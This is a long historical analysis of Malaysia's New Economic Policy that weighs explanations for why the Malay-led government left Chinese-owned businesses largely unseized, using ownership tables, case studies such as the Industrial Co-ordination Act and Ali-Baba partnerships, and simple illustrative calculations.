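Jomo (2004), in *The New Economic Policy and Interethnic Relations in Malaysia*, gives a reason to doubt that the old bargain survived the riots. He writes that voters rejected the Alliance in 1969, and that Razak's younger supporters then pushed the Tunku aside in a "palace coup" within UMNO. The Tunku and Tan had dismissed Aziz Ishak in 1963. If Jomo is right, the Tunku lost power partly because his party thought he had been too generous to people like Tan.

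The Tunku's side lost its influence gradually. In *The New Economic Policy and the United Malays National Organization*, Torii (1997) argues that UMNO did not put the policy fully into practice until 1973 because the Tunku and others in the party opposed moving quickly. Supporters of a stronger policy, including Mahathir Mohamad, then gained control. This suggests that some of the restraint in the first two years came from inside UMNO.

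Razak meanwhile replaced the Alliance with a much larger coalition. He brought in Gerakan and the People's Progressive Party, which had taken Chinese votes from the MCA in 1969, and the Islamic party PAS, which had taken Malay votes from UMNO. The coalition fought the August 1974 election as Barisan Nasional, the National Front.

In one way, having PAS in the government made it easier to keep the transfer limited. An UMNO leader who showed restraint always risked losing Malay voters to a rival that promised them more, and PAS had less freedom to make such promises while it was in the government. PAS left after a few years, but during the period of the toughest new laws, Razak faced no large Malay opposition party promising more than he did.

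The enlargement was a clear loss for the MCA. The coalition won 135 of the 154 seats in parliament in 1974, and 19 of these belonged to the MCA. If the MCA had carried out a threat to leave, like the one implied by Lim Chong Eu's demands in 1959, the coalition would still have had 116 seats, enough to amend the constitution. UMNO held only about 60 seats and could not govern alone, but it had several partners to choose from and did not need any one of them.

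Tan Siew Sin resigned in 1974 because of ill health, and his Chinese party, the MCA, lost the finance ministry. According to Torii, UMNO held all the main economic ministries from then on. He cites the political scientist R. S. Milne, who thought the MCA lost most of its influence over economic policy at this point. The Petroleum Development Act passed that year and the Industrial Co-ordination Act the next. The timing fits the idea that Tan had been restraining the government, but it is weak evidence because oil prices had just soared and Mahathir's side of UMNO was gaining strength before Tan left.

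### What the MCA could still bargain with

The MCA had already tried to win back its voters in the early 1970s by starting a Chinese Unity Movement, which attracted professionals, teachers, merchants and thousands of young people from the new villages. Heng thinks the movement's success led to its end. UMNO wanted a partner whom Chinese voters respected, but it found the campaign's ethnic appeals dangerous, and in June 1973 the newspapers stopped reporting on it. Tan soon expelled the movement's young leaders, and many of them joined Gerakan. The two needs that von Vorys identified now openly conflicted, because the MCA could not regain popular support without alarming the Malay leaders it worked with.

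In all five general elections from 1974 to 1990, more Chinese voters chose the DAP than chose the MCA or Gerakan. This makes it hard to argue that MCA leaders persuaded most of their community to accept the NEP. Many Chinese Malaysians put up with the policy while voting against the people who had agreed to it.

The MCA kept some leverage. UMNO candidates in mixed constituencies could still use Chinese votes where the Malay vote was split. Horowitz also credits the early Alliance with establishing a lasting principle that a government of one race was illegitimate. UMNO needed at least one credible Chinese partner to honour that principle, though the partner could be Gerakan rather than the MCA. The MCA could also work for its community outside the cabinet. Its Tunku Abdul Rahman College took in thousands of Chinese students who could not get places at state universities, though this left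 the university quota unchanged.

*Consociationalism and Coalition Politics in Malaysia* (Mauzy 1978), which draws partly on interviews from 1974 and 1975, defends the bargain view against objections of this kind. Mauzy argues that leaders can share power even where the communities are unequal and the system is not very democratic. She describes Barisan Nasional as less balanced and less democratic than the Alliance, but still consociational. She also argues that in a country like Malaysia such arrangements are more likely to keep the peace if the government restricts political competition. Horowitz reads the same events differently, writing that a new generation of Malay leaders "imposed" a new social contract.

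Mauzy may well be right that the coalition helped to prevent more riots, but her broader definition makes the theory less useful for explaining the majority's restraint over property. In *Coalition Rule by Pakatan Harapan, 2018-2020*, Mustafa, Aboo Talib and Muslim apply Lijphart's framework to a much later government, which gave its Malay-based parties more than their share of cabinet posts to win acceptance among Malays. If a coalition can count as consociational when the majority takes extra cabinet posts and the minority has no veto, then calling it consociational no longer shows that the minority could have stopped anything.

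The dispute over the Industrial Co-ordination Act gives some idea of what the MCA could still achieve. The Act at first exempted only manufacturers with share capital below 100,000 ringgit, a limit so low that most sizeable Chinese firms had to comply. The MCA complained in its newsletter that the Act contradicted the promise to redistribute mainly through growth. Gerakan and Chinese business groups also objected, and in 1977 the government raised the limit to 500,000 ringgit.

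The Chinese parties had asked for relief and their community received some. But by then the MCA had no economic ministry, no bloc of seats that the government depended on and no majority among Chinese voters. The manufacturers could put off building new factories, which was probably a stronger reason for the government to give way.

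## The view that each side needed the other

Another explanation for the government's restraint is that Malay leaders and Chinese business owners depended on each other. Malay leaders wanted economic growth, jobs for their voters and a Malay business class, and in the 1970s Chinese credit, skill and trade contacts could help them achieve these sooner. Chinese owners needed licences, contracts and protection from the state. On this view, the government did not seize Chinese firms because doing so would have destroyed much of their value. Heng similarly argues that UMNO leaders accommodated Chinese business mainly because they saw Chinese entrepreneurship as an asset for industrialising the country.

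### What the state could not easily take over

Chinese traders had long used their associations and chambers of commerce to find loans and learn about markets. According to Heng, they also highly valued a reputation for keeping their word, which made deals cheaper and less risky. Suppose a wholesaler supplies a shopkeeper with rice on 60 days' credit, without security, because he has dealt with the family for years. If the government seizes the shop, it gets the shelves and the rice, but the wholesaler will probably want cash from the new manager.

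The state found such networks hard to break into. *The New Economic Policy and Chinese in Malaysia* (Ng, 1998) reports that a subsidiary of PERNAS tried several times to enter the trade between Chinese Malaysians and China. *From tin to Ali Baba's gold* (Chin, 2007) describes a government-backed attempt by Bumiputera traders to cut Chinese wholesalers and retailers out of the fruit market. The Chinese traders responded with a boycott. The state corporations that failed in industry and commerce had plenty of public money, so they evidently needed more than money to succeed.

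Plantations are a counterexample. Thillainathan finds no marked difference before 1985 between plantation companies with Malay managers and those with Chinese ones, and none of them failed. In banking, however, a disproportionate share of the banks that failed up to the late 1990s had Malay managers. A large estate company has procedures and salaried staff that can outlast a change of owner, whereas a family firm may depend on its owners' knowledge and contacts. The largest plantation companies were also mostly British. The government could therefore do without Chinese managers in an industry where it had relatively little to take from Chinese owners.

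Chinese firms could not easily do without the state. Ng writes that most ministries and state governments reserved at least 30 per cent of their contracts for Malay companies, and in practice far more. A Chinese builder who wanted this work needed a Malay partner.

### How an Ali-Baba arrangement worked

Malaysians call the resulting deals "Ali-Baba" arrangements. Ali is a common Malay name. "Baba" usually means someone from the long-settled Chinese families who speak Malay at home, but here it stands for any Chinese businessperson.

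As an invented example, suppose a ministry reserves a contract to build a school for Bumiputera firms.

1. Ali, who knows the officials, sets up a company and wins the contract for 1 million ringgit.
2. He passes the work to Baba's building firm and keeps 50,000 ringgit for his name and his connections.
3. Baba supplies the money, workers and machines, and builds the school for 800,000 ringgit.
4. Baba receives the remaining 950,000 ringgit, which leaves him a profit of 150,000.

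If open competition would have brought the price down to 850,000 ringgit, taxpayers have paid 150,000 too much. Ali gets 50,000 of this. Baba gets the other 100,000, which raises his profit to 150,000 from the 50,000 he would have made on the same job in an open tender. Chinese firms with good connections could therefore do better under the preferences than without them. But if many builders want to work with Ali, he can demand a larger fee, and Baba's profit may fall back to 50,000 or less.

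Heng traces the practice to the 1960s, before the NEP, when UMNO politicians and other well-connected Malays won contracts for rural roads and land settlement and subcontracted them to Chinese firms. It spread under the NEP, especially in commerce, construction and transport. Some Malay partners took a commission, and others took a share of the profits. An anonymous non-Bumiputera supplier interviewed for *NEP*, a Malaysiakini news report on these partnerships, said he still made a profit by selling through Bumiputera contractors, while the government paid at least double what he would have charged it directly. His figure may not be typical.

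Each partner had some hold over the other. Ali could take the next contract to another builder, Baba could stop work on the current one, and neither would have wanted to explain the deal to a court.

### How Chinese firms adapted

Large companies had the most to offer a powerful partner. After the MCA lost the finance ministry in 1974, the owners of these companies increasingly went directly to Malay patrons in UMNO, the royal families and the senior civil service. Chin, drawing on work by Edmund Terence Gomez and Peter Searle, reports that the owners brought influential Bumiputera and Bumiputera capital into family businesses. Heng names Robert Kuok, Lim Goh Tong and Vincent Tan among the tycoons who relied heavily on such patrons for licences and contracts. Tan's rapid rise owed much to his ties with Mahathir and Daim Zainuddin.

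Kuok's group and Hong Leong, another large Chinese company, formed joint ventures with Malay conglomerates and readily accepted the government's guidelines on ownership and management. In return, according to Ng, they had more freedom to expand. This is close to the exchange in the dependence view, where an owner gives up part of a business and is allowed to grow the rest.

Small family firms found this much harder. Ng writes that their owners had built them up over years of long hours and risk, and now had to find partners of another culture and religion to share the results. Many tried to avoid the rule by keeping their capital just below its threshold or splitting one firm into two. Others moved their money from factories into property, finance and commerce, where returns came quickly and the manufacturing rules did not apply. Some large companies moved their headquarters and most of their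 capital abroad.

The MCA tried to give smaller owners more weight by combining their resources. Its president, Lee San Choon, urged family businesses to join together in modern corporations, and in 1975 the party founded Multi-Purpose Holdings as an example. Chinese clan associations set up similar companies. Under its manager, Tan Koon Swan, Multi-Purpose bought other firms so quickly that it became one of the largest companies on the Kuala Lumpur stock exchange.

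Multi-Purpose then tried to take over United Malayan Banking Corporation, the country's third-largest bank, but UMNO's youth wing campaigned successfully against the purchase. Multi-Purpose was left with a large stake but without full control, and Daim bought that stake in 1984. Multi-Purpose did not withstand the recession of the mid-1980s, during which Tan Koon Swan was also fighting a rival for the leadership of the MCA. Kuok led a rescue, and in 1989 the party sold its share to another Chinese-owned group.

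Heng considers UMNO's opposition a major reason for the failure. UMNO leaders accepted that Malay entrepreneurs would use the money and skill of individual Chinese businesspeople, but they were less willing to let a large company led by the MCA compete with state-backed institutions. Their dependence on Chinese business as a whole gave any one owner less power than it might seem to, because a patron could replace one Chinese partner with another, and UMNO resisted the kind of organisation that might have bargained for all of them.

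### The Industrial Co-ordination Act of 1975

The best test of Chinese business's bargaining power is the Industrial Co-ordination Act of 1975, which required manufacturers to hold a licence. Since 1969 companies had needed the trade ministry's approval to build or expand factories. The Act put this requirement into law and extended it to existing factories. It defined manufacturing broadly enough to include restoring antique furniture. According to *The Rights of Manufacturers in Malaysia Under the Industrial Co-Ordination Act 1975* (1979), an article in the Malaya Law Review, existing manufacturers had one year to apply. If they carried on without a licence, the state could seize their machinery, goods and raw materials.

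Under the policy that went with the Act, firms above a certain size had to reserve 30 per cent of their shares for Malay interests and ensure that Malays made up 30 per cent of their workforce. But the Act itself let the authorities put any condition they thought fit on a licence, and change it later after consulting the manufacturer, whether or not he agreed. He also needed permission to make a new product or transfer the licence.

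According to the law review article, officials could set conditions so harsh that an owner had to close the business or transfer it to someone who could get better terms. Ministers had promised that existing manufacturers would keep their agreed terms, but the Act did not require this. Business owners accepted the need for industrial planning, according to the article, but feared that the state would use the licences to expropriate them indirectly.

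Chinese and foreign companies protested strongly, and investment fell sharply in 1975. The government then gave way in stages.

| Date | Concession |
|---|---|
| 1975 to 1976 | The government postpones enforcement until May 1976 and raises the capital below which a firm needs no licence from 100,000 to 250,000 ringgit |
| July 1976 | The prime minister tells parliament that the ownership requirement will not apply uniformly to every company |
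| 1977 | Firms with less than 500,000 ringgit no longer need Bumiputera shareholders; an official takes over licensing from the trade minister, and firms can appeal to the minister |
| 1979 | An advisory council takes over complaints about refused licences; companies that have met the NEP's targets get tax reductions |
| From 1986 | The government gradually relaxes the rules, and from 1990 small and medium-sized firms need no Bumiputera shareholders |

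Sources differ about the 500,000 ringgit limit. Torii lists it as the new limit for needing a licence. The law review article, written two years after the change, still gives the licence limit as 250,000 ringgit and applies the 500,000 limit only to Bumiputera shareholding. Heng agrees about the shareholding limit. If the article is right, a factory with 300,000 ringgit of capital and 40 workers still needed a licence, but its owners could keep all the shares.

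The order of events fits the dependence view, but it is weak evidence that the Act caused investment to fall. Investment fell during a world recession and before any firm had to comply, so owners may have been reacting to poor sales or to what they expected the Act to do.

Torii adds a political explanation. Razak died in January 1976, and his successor, Hussein Onn, favoured a more flexible policy. Razak's closest advisers, who had pressed most strongly for Malay interests, lost a struggle within UMNO, and two of them were later arrested on charges of working with communists. A softer law might have followed even without the protests.

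These explanations are compatible. Hussein had said the policy needed to take account of economic conditions, and a government that wants investors back may make concessions to them even if it did not drive them away. Mahathir, who was then deputy prime minister and later did much to shape the concessions, promised that the Act "will not be allowed to become a disincentive to private investment". Heng quotes this from James Jesudason's 1989 book on Chinese business and multinational companies in Malaysia.

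Private investment fell again a decade later. By Ng's figures, it grew by 11.6 per cent in 1983 and 5.2 per cent in 1984, then shrank by 8.1 per cent in 1985 and 16.7 per cent in 1986. The government relaxed the ownership rules from 1986. This fall also coincided with a recession, so the figures do not show how much of it the rules caused. But for the second time in ten years, the government had responded to falling investment by reducing its demands on owners.

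Foreign companies probably had more to do with this than Chinese ones. Heng writes that most of the relaxation in the 1980s was for firms producing for export, though small and medium-sized Chinese businesses also benefited. The government often preferred foreign partners to Chinese ones. Ng reports hardly any direct Chinese participation in PERNAS's many joint ventures with foreign companies or in the state's heavy industry projects. The 1977 exemption is better evidence of Chinese bargaining power, because it mainly helped small family manufacturers by letting them keep all their shares, which the 1975 rules would not have allowed.

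None of these concessions removed the wide power to set conditions. The law review article calls the transfer of licensing from the minister to an official "cosmetic", since the prime minister appointed the official. Manufacturers got gentler treatment but little more legal protection. A later government could break Mahathir's promise, just as one could have broken Razak's from 1971. The owners' main security was that they could stop investing again.

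### When restraint pays better than seizure

A simple calculation shows why a majority might leave a minority's businesses alone even if it cared only about its own income. Suppose the majority earns 60 a year. The minority earns 40, all from businesses the majority could seize.

If the majority seizes them, it gets only half of the 40, because some owners leave and the businesses lose skill, credit and customers. It then earns 80, but its income grows by only 4 per cent a year because investors are frightened. If it holds back, it collects a tenth of the 40 through taxes, cheap shares and payments to partners. It then earns 64, and its income grows by 7 per cent a year.

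After *t* years the majority earns 80 × 1.04^*t* with seizure and 64 × 1.07^*t* with restraint. Restraint gives the larger income once (1.07 / 1.04)^*t* is greater than 80 / 64, which happens after about 8 years, when the majority earns about 109 with seizure and 110 with restraint. After 20 years it earns 175 with seizure and 248 with restraint. But with restraint the majority earns less in each of the early years, and its total income since the start does not catch up until the fifteenth year.

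These numbers are invented, but the 7 per cent is realistic. Heng gives average growth under the NEP as 6.7 per cent a year, and Jomo notes that the planners had assumed 8. Nobody knows how fast Malaysia would have grown after a seizure, and the result depends heavily on that growth rate.

| Change to the example | Years until restraint gives the higher yearly income |
|---|---|
| No change | 8 |
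| Seized businesses keep all of their income | 16 |
| Income grows by 6 per cent a year after seizure | 24 |
| Income grows by 7 per cent or more after seizure | Never |

The majority therefore gains more from restraint than from seizure only if seizure slows growth, and that takes longer to happen if the majority can run the businesses as well as their owners did, as AIs might. If less than a tenth of the minority's income survived seizure, the majority would gain more from restraint from the first year.

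How far ahead the leaders look also matters. Malaysia holds an election at least every five years, and a prime minister who thought only of the next one would do better to seize assets. UMNO could reasonably expect to govern for much longer, which gave it more reason to wait. But Jesudason concluded that its leaders had put short-term ethnic gains before long-term growth.

The calculation treats the majority as a single person, but the people who decided whether to hold back were not typical Malays. They and their associates got a large part of the cheap shares and the partners' fees, so holding back could be profitable for them from the start.

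### Patronage and passive owners

One objection to the whole arrangement is that the partnerships rewarded Malays for having connections, when the NEP was supposed to create a Malay business class. Heng summarises the complaints of several critics, including Jesudason, Gomez and Jomo, that the policy produced rentiers, who live on income from property or privilege rather than work, and encouraged corruption and the use of money to win contests within UMNO. *The Contradiction of Entrepreneurship through Affirmative Action* (Shome and Hamidon, 2009) attributes the failure to reach the 30 per cent target to a shortage of Malay entrepreneurs with the necessary skills.

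The share requirement gave Chinese owners little reason to teach their partners anything. Paul Low, then vice-president of the Federation of Malaysian Manufacturers, told Malaysiakini that if he had to meet the 30 per cent rule, he would choose "a partner who will give me the least problems". A partner who wanted to learn the business, see the accounts and have a say in decisions would give him more problems than one who only collected a fee.

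A businessman who grew rich through patronage could also lose his fortune after his patron lost power. Thillainathan retells several cases from Searle's 1999 study of Malay capitalists, including that of Syed Kechik, a confidant of Sabah's chief minister who grew rich from timber on 270 square miles of land in the state. After the chief minister lost power in 1976, Syed Kechik moved to Kuala Lumpur, where he failed to get official approval to take control of a bank or build a large property development. His business did not survive the crash of the mid-1980s.

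Defenders of the partnerships can point to Malay owners who did learn. Shamsuddin Abdul Kadir, a former telecommunications official, founded Sapura, which began making telephones for the domestic market in 1977. It later sold specialist equipment abroad, and exports contributed 170 million ringgit to its profits in 1993, up from 2 million in 1989. Sapura is good evidence against the claim that the NEP created only passive owners, but weaker evidence for partnerships with Chinese firms, because it licensed its technology from foreign companies.

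Chin gives examples that fit this view better. In the 1990s Chinese and Bumiputera partners formed more equal joint ventures in tin mining, shoe manufacturing and rice harvesting, and the Bumiputera partners acquired technology and skills. But these ventures mostly came after the NEP had ended. *The politics of affirmative action*, a more recent working paper from a United Nations research institute, still finds that the government has been unable to determine how Malay-owned businesses develop.

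The objection is therefore largely right about the policy's aim of creating Malay entrepreneurs. It is weaker against the claim that dependence prevented confiscation. Ali's fee depends on Baba's firm staying in business, so even an idle partner with friends in the cabinet has a reason to oppose seizing it. A Malay entrepreneur who has learned to do without Chinese partners has less reason to protect them, and might want a competitor removed. The more such entrepreneurs the NEP trained, the weaker this restraint would become.

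Most Malays never had a Chinese business partner, or a fee from one to lose. Jomo writes that the joint ventures caused considerable resentment, especially among people who could not get into them. A Malay contractor without connections saw reserved contracts go to politicians' friends and some of the profits go to Chinese firms, so he had little reason to defend either.

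## The view that growth and foreign owners paid

Razak and his planners expected growth to let them keep their promise that no group would lose. *The Fourth Malaysia Plan*, the government's programme for 1981 to 1985, repeated that the transformation had to happen "within the context of an expanding economy". On this view, the majority left Chinese businesses alone mainly because it could get what it wanted from the new companies and jobs the economy produced every year, and from foreign shareholders, who could give up part of their share to make room for everyone else.

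These shareholders could not vote in Malaysian elections, and those who sold could take the money home. According to Lee, one reason for the ownership targets was the wish to end foreign dominance, a legacy of colonial rule.

### What each group owned

Jomo collected the official ownership figures from successive Malaysia Plans. The table gives the face value of each group's shares in millions of ringgit, with its percentage of the total in brackets.

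| Owner | 1970 | 1975 | 1980 | 1985 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumiputera individuals and trust agencies | 126 (2.4) | 1,394 (9.2) | 4,051 (12.5) | 14,883 (19.1) | 20,878 (19.3) |
| Other Malaysians | 1,827 (34.3) | 5,653 (37.5) | 14,443 (44.6) | 42,783 (54.9) | 59,974 (55.3) |
| Chinese (part of the row above) | 1,451 (27.2) | no figure | no figure | 26,033 (33.4) | 49,297 (45.5) |
| Foreigners | 3,377 (63.4) | 8,037 (53.3) | 13,927 (42.9) | 20,298 (26.0) | 27,526 (25.4) |
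| All owners | 5,329 | 15,084 | 32,420 | 77,964 | 108,377 |

The 1990 figures are revised. The Malaysian government's 1991 review of the policy, reproduced in its *Dasar Pembangunan Baru* (2020), originally put the shares at 20.3 per cent for Bumiputera, 44.9 for Chinese and 25.1 for foreigners. On either count, the foreign share fell by about 38 percentage points in twenty years, and other Malaysians gained more of that than Bumiputera did.

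The rise in the Chinese share from 27 to 45 per cent is partly due to a change in how officials classified shares. In 1985 they listed "locally controlled companies", whose owners they could not identify by ethnicity, on a separate line with 11.8 per cent of all shares. By 1990 they had assigned most of these to the Chinese. On the same basis, the Chinese share for 1985 would have been 45.2 per cent, so it hardly changed in the second half of the decade. Jomo reports that some analysts think Bumiputera politicians who wanted to hide their business interests owned part of these companies. Between 1969 and 1985, two years in which the statistics listed the companies separately, the Chinese share rose by 11 or 12 points with or without them.

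No group's holdings fell in ringgit from one date in the table to the next. Consumer prices rose by an average of 4.6 per cent a year, so by 1990 they were about two and a half times as high as in 1970. After adjusting for inflation, foreign holdings were still about three times as large as in 1970, and Chinese holdings about fourteen times. But the foreign owners had often changed by 1990. The shareholders who sold Guthrie in 1981 had left with their money, and Japanese and American manufacturers had arrived.

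The best evidence for the growth view is that 95 per cent of the share capital of 1990 did not exist in 1970. The shares Chinese Malaysians held in 1970 had a face value equal to 1.3 per cent of the 1990 total. Seizing them would have gained Bumiputera little compared with a claim on the share capital created later. These figures somewhat understate the value of seizure, because whoever owned the companies of 1970 also benefited from the profits those companies later made and reinvested.

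### How a share can fall while a holding grows

A group's holding is its share multiplied by the total. If its share falls from 60 per cent to 30, the total must at least double to keep its holding from shrinking. In general, the total must grow by a factor of at least the old share divided by the new one.

| Case | Change in share (per cent) | Size the total must reach for the holding not to fall | Growth needed per year over 20 years |
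|---|---|---|---|
| Foreigners, as planned | 63.3 to 30 | 2.1 times | 3.8 per cent |
| Foreigners, as it turned out | 63.4 to 25.4 | 2.5 times | 4.7 per cent |
| Other Malaysians, in an invented Malaysia without foreign owners | 97.6 to 70 | 1.4 times | 1.7 per cent |

Total share capital grew about eightfold after inflation, far more than any of these cases required. It also grew much faster than the economy, whose real output was 3.7 times as large in 1990 as in 1970. Some of the difference probably came from family businesses that became companies, public money that went into state enterprises, and firms that turned past profits into new shares, none of which necessarily made the country richer. But even if company wealth had only kept pace with output, foreign holdings would have grown by almost half in real terms.

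The invented case suggests that growth mattered more than foreign owners for keeping Razak's promise. With no foreign owners, growth of 1.7 per cent a year would have been enough to raise the Bumiputera share to 30 per cent without reducing anyone's holdings. But other Malaysians' share would have fallen by more than a quarter, whereas it actually rose by 21 points. Chinese owners who already distrusted the government would probably have found a falling share much harder to accept, even if their wealth was growing.

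Jobs followed the same pattern. By the Government of Malaysia's figures, Bumiputera held 84,400 manufacturing jobs in 1970 (28.9 per cent of the total) and 605,700 in 1990 (49.1 per cent). Everyone else's share fell from 71 to 51 per cent, but the number of jobs they held tripled, from about 208,000 to 628,000.

Fast growth also made the 30 per cent target harder to reach. The planners had projected that total share capital would grow by 14.5 per cent a year and Bumiputera holdings by 30 per cent. According to the first count, Bumiputera holdings grew by 29.6 per cent a year, almost as planned, but the total grew by 16.3 per cent. If the projections were in current prices, as the results were, those holdings would have been about 28 per cent of the total the planners expected.

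### What the ownership figures could hide

The official figures use face value, so a share with a face value of 1 ringgit counts as 1 ringgit even if it trades at 5. Jomo cites Fong's calculation for companies listed on the stock exchange. At face value, Bumiputera owned 29.4 per cent of these companies in 1988, other Malaysians 41.9 and foreigners 28.7. At market prices in March 1989, the figures were 34.5, 33.3 and 32.2 per cent. Bumiputera and foreign investors tended to own the larger and more successful companies, so the official figures probably exaggerate the Chinese share.

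The correction for other Malaysians is about a fifth, too small to turn the Chinese gain into a loss. Even on the narrow 1985 count, leaving out every locally controlled company, the face value of Chinese holdings had grown about ninefold after inflation. Their real market value could have fallen since 1970 only if the market value of each ringgit of face value had dropped by almost 90 per cent.

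Nominee companies held 8.5 per cent of share capital in 1990. If all of these shares had belonged to Bumiputera, the Bumiputera share would have been about 28 per cent, still below the target. If they had all belonged to foreigners, the foreign share would have been about 34 per cent. In either case, Chinese and foreign owners would have held shares worth much more than in 1970.

Small businesses are harder to account for. The figures exclude unincorporated shops and, according to Jomo, private limited companies too. Household incomes give an indirect check, since they include what shopkeepers earn. At 1978 prices, the average Chinese household on the peninsula earned 632 ringgit a month in 1970 and 1,086 in 1984. In *Malaysia's New Economic Policy, Growth and Distribution*, Thillainathan and Cheong (2016) report that the poorest 40 per cent of Chinese households received 14.7 per cent of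 all Chinese income in 1970 and 14.2 per cent in the mid-1980s. These figures imply that the poorer households' real income rose by about two thirds. But averages don't show individual losses, such as those of a lorry owner who lost his permit. Thillainathan and Cheong also note that Chinese businesses faced more Malay competition in transport, construction and shopkeeping.

The most serious objection is that these comparisons all start from 1970. It might be fairer to compare what Chinese owners held in 1990 with what they would have held that year without the policy. As foreigners sold, Chinese businesspeople could have bought more of the shares that went to Bumiputera. If they had bought all of the 17 percentage points that Bumiputera gained, they would have held about 18 billion ringgit more in 1990, at face value. This is a rough upper limit, since others would have bought some of the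 shares and Chinese buyers would have had to find the money.

There is good reason to think some loss of this kind occurred. UMNO's youth wing had helped stop the MCA's company from taking over a large bank, and the state took many of the new opportunities in industry. From 1976 to 1986, state enterprises put up 44.1 per cent of the capital in newly approved manufacturing projects, and Chinese investors put up 27.3 per cent. The size of the loss also depends on whether the policy slowed growth, and on whether there would have been more riots without it, which nobody can know. Razak had promised only that people would keep what they already held. Most Chinese owners of company shares did, but the policy may still have cost them something.

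### Where the money came from

The state used public funds to buy out foreign plantation owners at market prices, so the owners did not pay for the transfer in the ordinary sense. They mattered because they owned large businesses that the state could buy without forcing any Chinese owner to sell.

Oil money helped fill these funds. Production rose from 18,000 barrels a day in 1970 to 622,500 in 1990, and the share of oil and gas in export earnings rose from 4 to 16 per cent. The planners had expected mining, including oil, to make up 2.6 per cent of the economy by 1990, but it reached 9.7 per cent. Foreign oil companies did pay, through the new contracts they had to sign with Petronas, and so did the oil-producing states, which had given up their oil rights.

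The government treated foreign manufacturers much more generously. Textile and electronics firms came to Malaysia in the 1970s to produce for export. According to Thillainathan and Cheong, firms that exported everything they made were exempt from direct and indirect taxes. Foreigners could wholly own a factory that exported at least 80 per cent of its output. These firms contributed mainly by creating jobs, which rural Malays could take without displacing anyone. Manufactured goods rose from 12 per cent of exports in 1970 to 60 per cent in 1990, while rubber fell from 33 to 4 per cent.

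In the early 1980s, growth no longer covered the cost of the transfer, and the government was passing part of it on to future taxpayers. The economy grew by 7.1 per cent a year from 1971 to 1975 and 8.6 per cent from 1976 to 1980, but only 5.1 per cent in the next five years. The government kept spending and borrowed more. Its deficit averaged 6.6 per cent of national income in the 1970s and 14.8 per cent from 1981 to 1983. Thillainathan and Cheong attribute much of this to the cost of restructuring, including state companies that lost money. By 1987, according to Jomo, the government had a stake in 1,148 enterprises, and almost half were making losses.

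### The recession of 1985 and 1986

Prices for Malaysia's main exports then collapsed. Palm oil fell from 424 US dollars a tonne in 1984 to 289 in 1985, and tin export earnings fell by more than half in 1986. The economy shrank in 1985, and unemployment reached 8.3 per cent in 1986. Public sector debt rose from 50 per cent of national income in 1980 to 132 per cent in 1986. New Malay businesses suffered badly. The Government of Malaysia estimated that Bumiputera made up about 40 per cent of bankrupts in the recession, although they were a small minority of entrepreneurs.

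The government responded by asking less of owners. Mahathir announced that the 30 per cent target was suspended, and made sure foreign investors and readers of the Chinese press heard this. Foreigners could now own all of a factory that exported half its output or employed at least 350 people. The government also relaxed its rules on manufacturing licences and its guidelines on company takeovers.

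Foreign manufacturers gained the most. Their share of the capital in newly approved manufacturing projects rose from 28.6 per cent in 1976–1986 to 61.3 per cent in 1987–1990, while state enterprises' share fell from 44.1 to 18.2 per cent. This leaves about 20 per cent for Chinese investors, down from 27, although total investment grew so much that the amount they invested in ringgit may still have risen. In 1991 the government was still only promising to relax the ownership guidelines for local exporters.

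The growth view implies that redistribution should stall when growth does, and it did. The Bumiputera share had climbed from 2.4 to 18.7 per cent by 1983, but reached only 19.1 per cent in 1985. Trust agencies had less money to buy shares, and companies faced less pressure to issue them.

After 1986, however, the economy grew fast again but the Bumiputera share barely moved, standing at 19.3 per cent in 1990. The government had revived growth partly by relaxing the rules that had moved shares to Bumiputera, so growth and redistribution now conflicted. Officials increasingly turned to privatisation, which let them sell public enterprises to Bumiputera buyers. Thillainathan and Cheong point out that this reduced the need to force private non-Bumiputera owners to give up shares.

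The recession also shows a limit of the growth view. If growth alone had protected Chinese property, the danger should have been greatest in 1985 and 1986, when the government was short of money, Malay businesses were failing and the 30 per cent target was becoming harder to meet. Yet the government did not seize Chinese companies to make up the difference. Growth made the transfer affordable, but something else, such as the need for investors, must have restrained the government when growth stopped. The recession was short, though, and a ten-year slump might have ended differently.

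## The view that coercion and slow departure did the work

The need for investors may explain why the government left Chinese companies alone in the 1985 recession, but not why Chinese Malaysians accepted the policy in the first place. A harsher view of the NEP is that they had little choice. UMNO's leaders controlled the army and the police, worked out the terms while parliament could not meet, and then made it a crime to question the most important terms. Families who could not accept this left one at a time, taking their savings and degrees with them. If this view is right, the government stopped short of expulsion and confiscation partly because it did not need either.

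### Twenty-one months without parliament

Razak's National Operations Council governed from May 1969 until parliament met again in February 1971. Its members were the leaders of the MCA and the Indian party, Malay politicians, senior officials, and the heads of the army and the police. The government could make law by ordinance, without a vote. In July 1969 the education minister announced that English-language schools, which many Chinese and Indian families preferred, would switch to Malay year by year from 1970.

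The government could also imprison its critics without trial. Under the Internal Security Act of 1960, the home minister could detain for two years anyone he considered a threat to security, and could renew the order as often as he liked. Within days of the riots, the police detained Lim Kit Siang, a newly elected DAP member of parliament, and held him until October 1970. The government did not revoke the 1969 emergency proclamation until 2011, decades after the council had ended.

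The government was still using detention near the end of the NEP. In 1987 Chinese educationists protested because it was sending administrators without the right qualifications to Chinese schools, and UMNO's youth wing threatened a rally of 500,000 people against the protesters. The police then detained more than a hundred people, including opposition politicians, campaigners and some members of the governing parties.

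The ruling party and the government also punished some Malays who wanted more from the state. UMNO expelled Mahathir in 1969 for attacking the Tunku, and the government kept his book on the position of the Malays banned until he became prime minister. In 1974, after students protested about poverty among Malay rubber farmers, the police detained the youth leader Anwar Ibrahim for almost two years. A government that could silence its Malay critics was freer to keep the transfer within limits, because it did not have to meet every demand made in the name of Malays.

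### What nobody could question

In 1970 the government used its emergency powers to widen the sedition law, and parliament wrote the change into the constitution in March 1971, by 125 votes to 17. It became a crime to question the citizenship rules, Malay's status as the national language, the special position of the Malays under Article 153, or the sovereignty of the Malay rulers. Members of parliament lost their usual immunity when they spoke on these subjects in the chamber. Any later change to the protected articles would need the rulers' consent.

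People could still criticise how officials carried out these provisions. A politician could complain that a university had run its quota unfairly, for example, but risked prosecution if he said there should be no quota. This made it very hard for Chinese parties to campaign for an end to the preferences, which the NEP greatly expanded within months.

The law also protected Chinese and Indian Malaysians. Malay politicians could no longer call for the removal of their citizenship, and the article on the national language also protects the teaching and use of other languages. Mark Koding, an MP from Sabah, argued in parliament in 1978 that the state should close Chinese and Tamil schools, and a court convicted him of sedition. The amendment therefore barred challenges to both halves of the 1957 settlement, although the government alone decided whom to prosecute.

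### Was the takeover planned?

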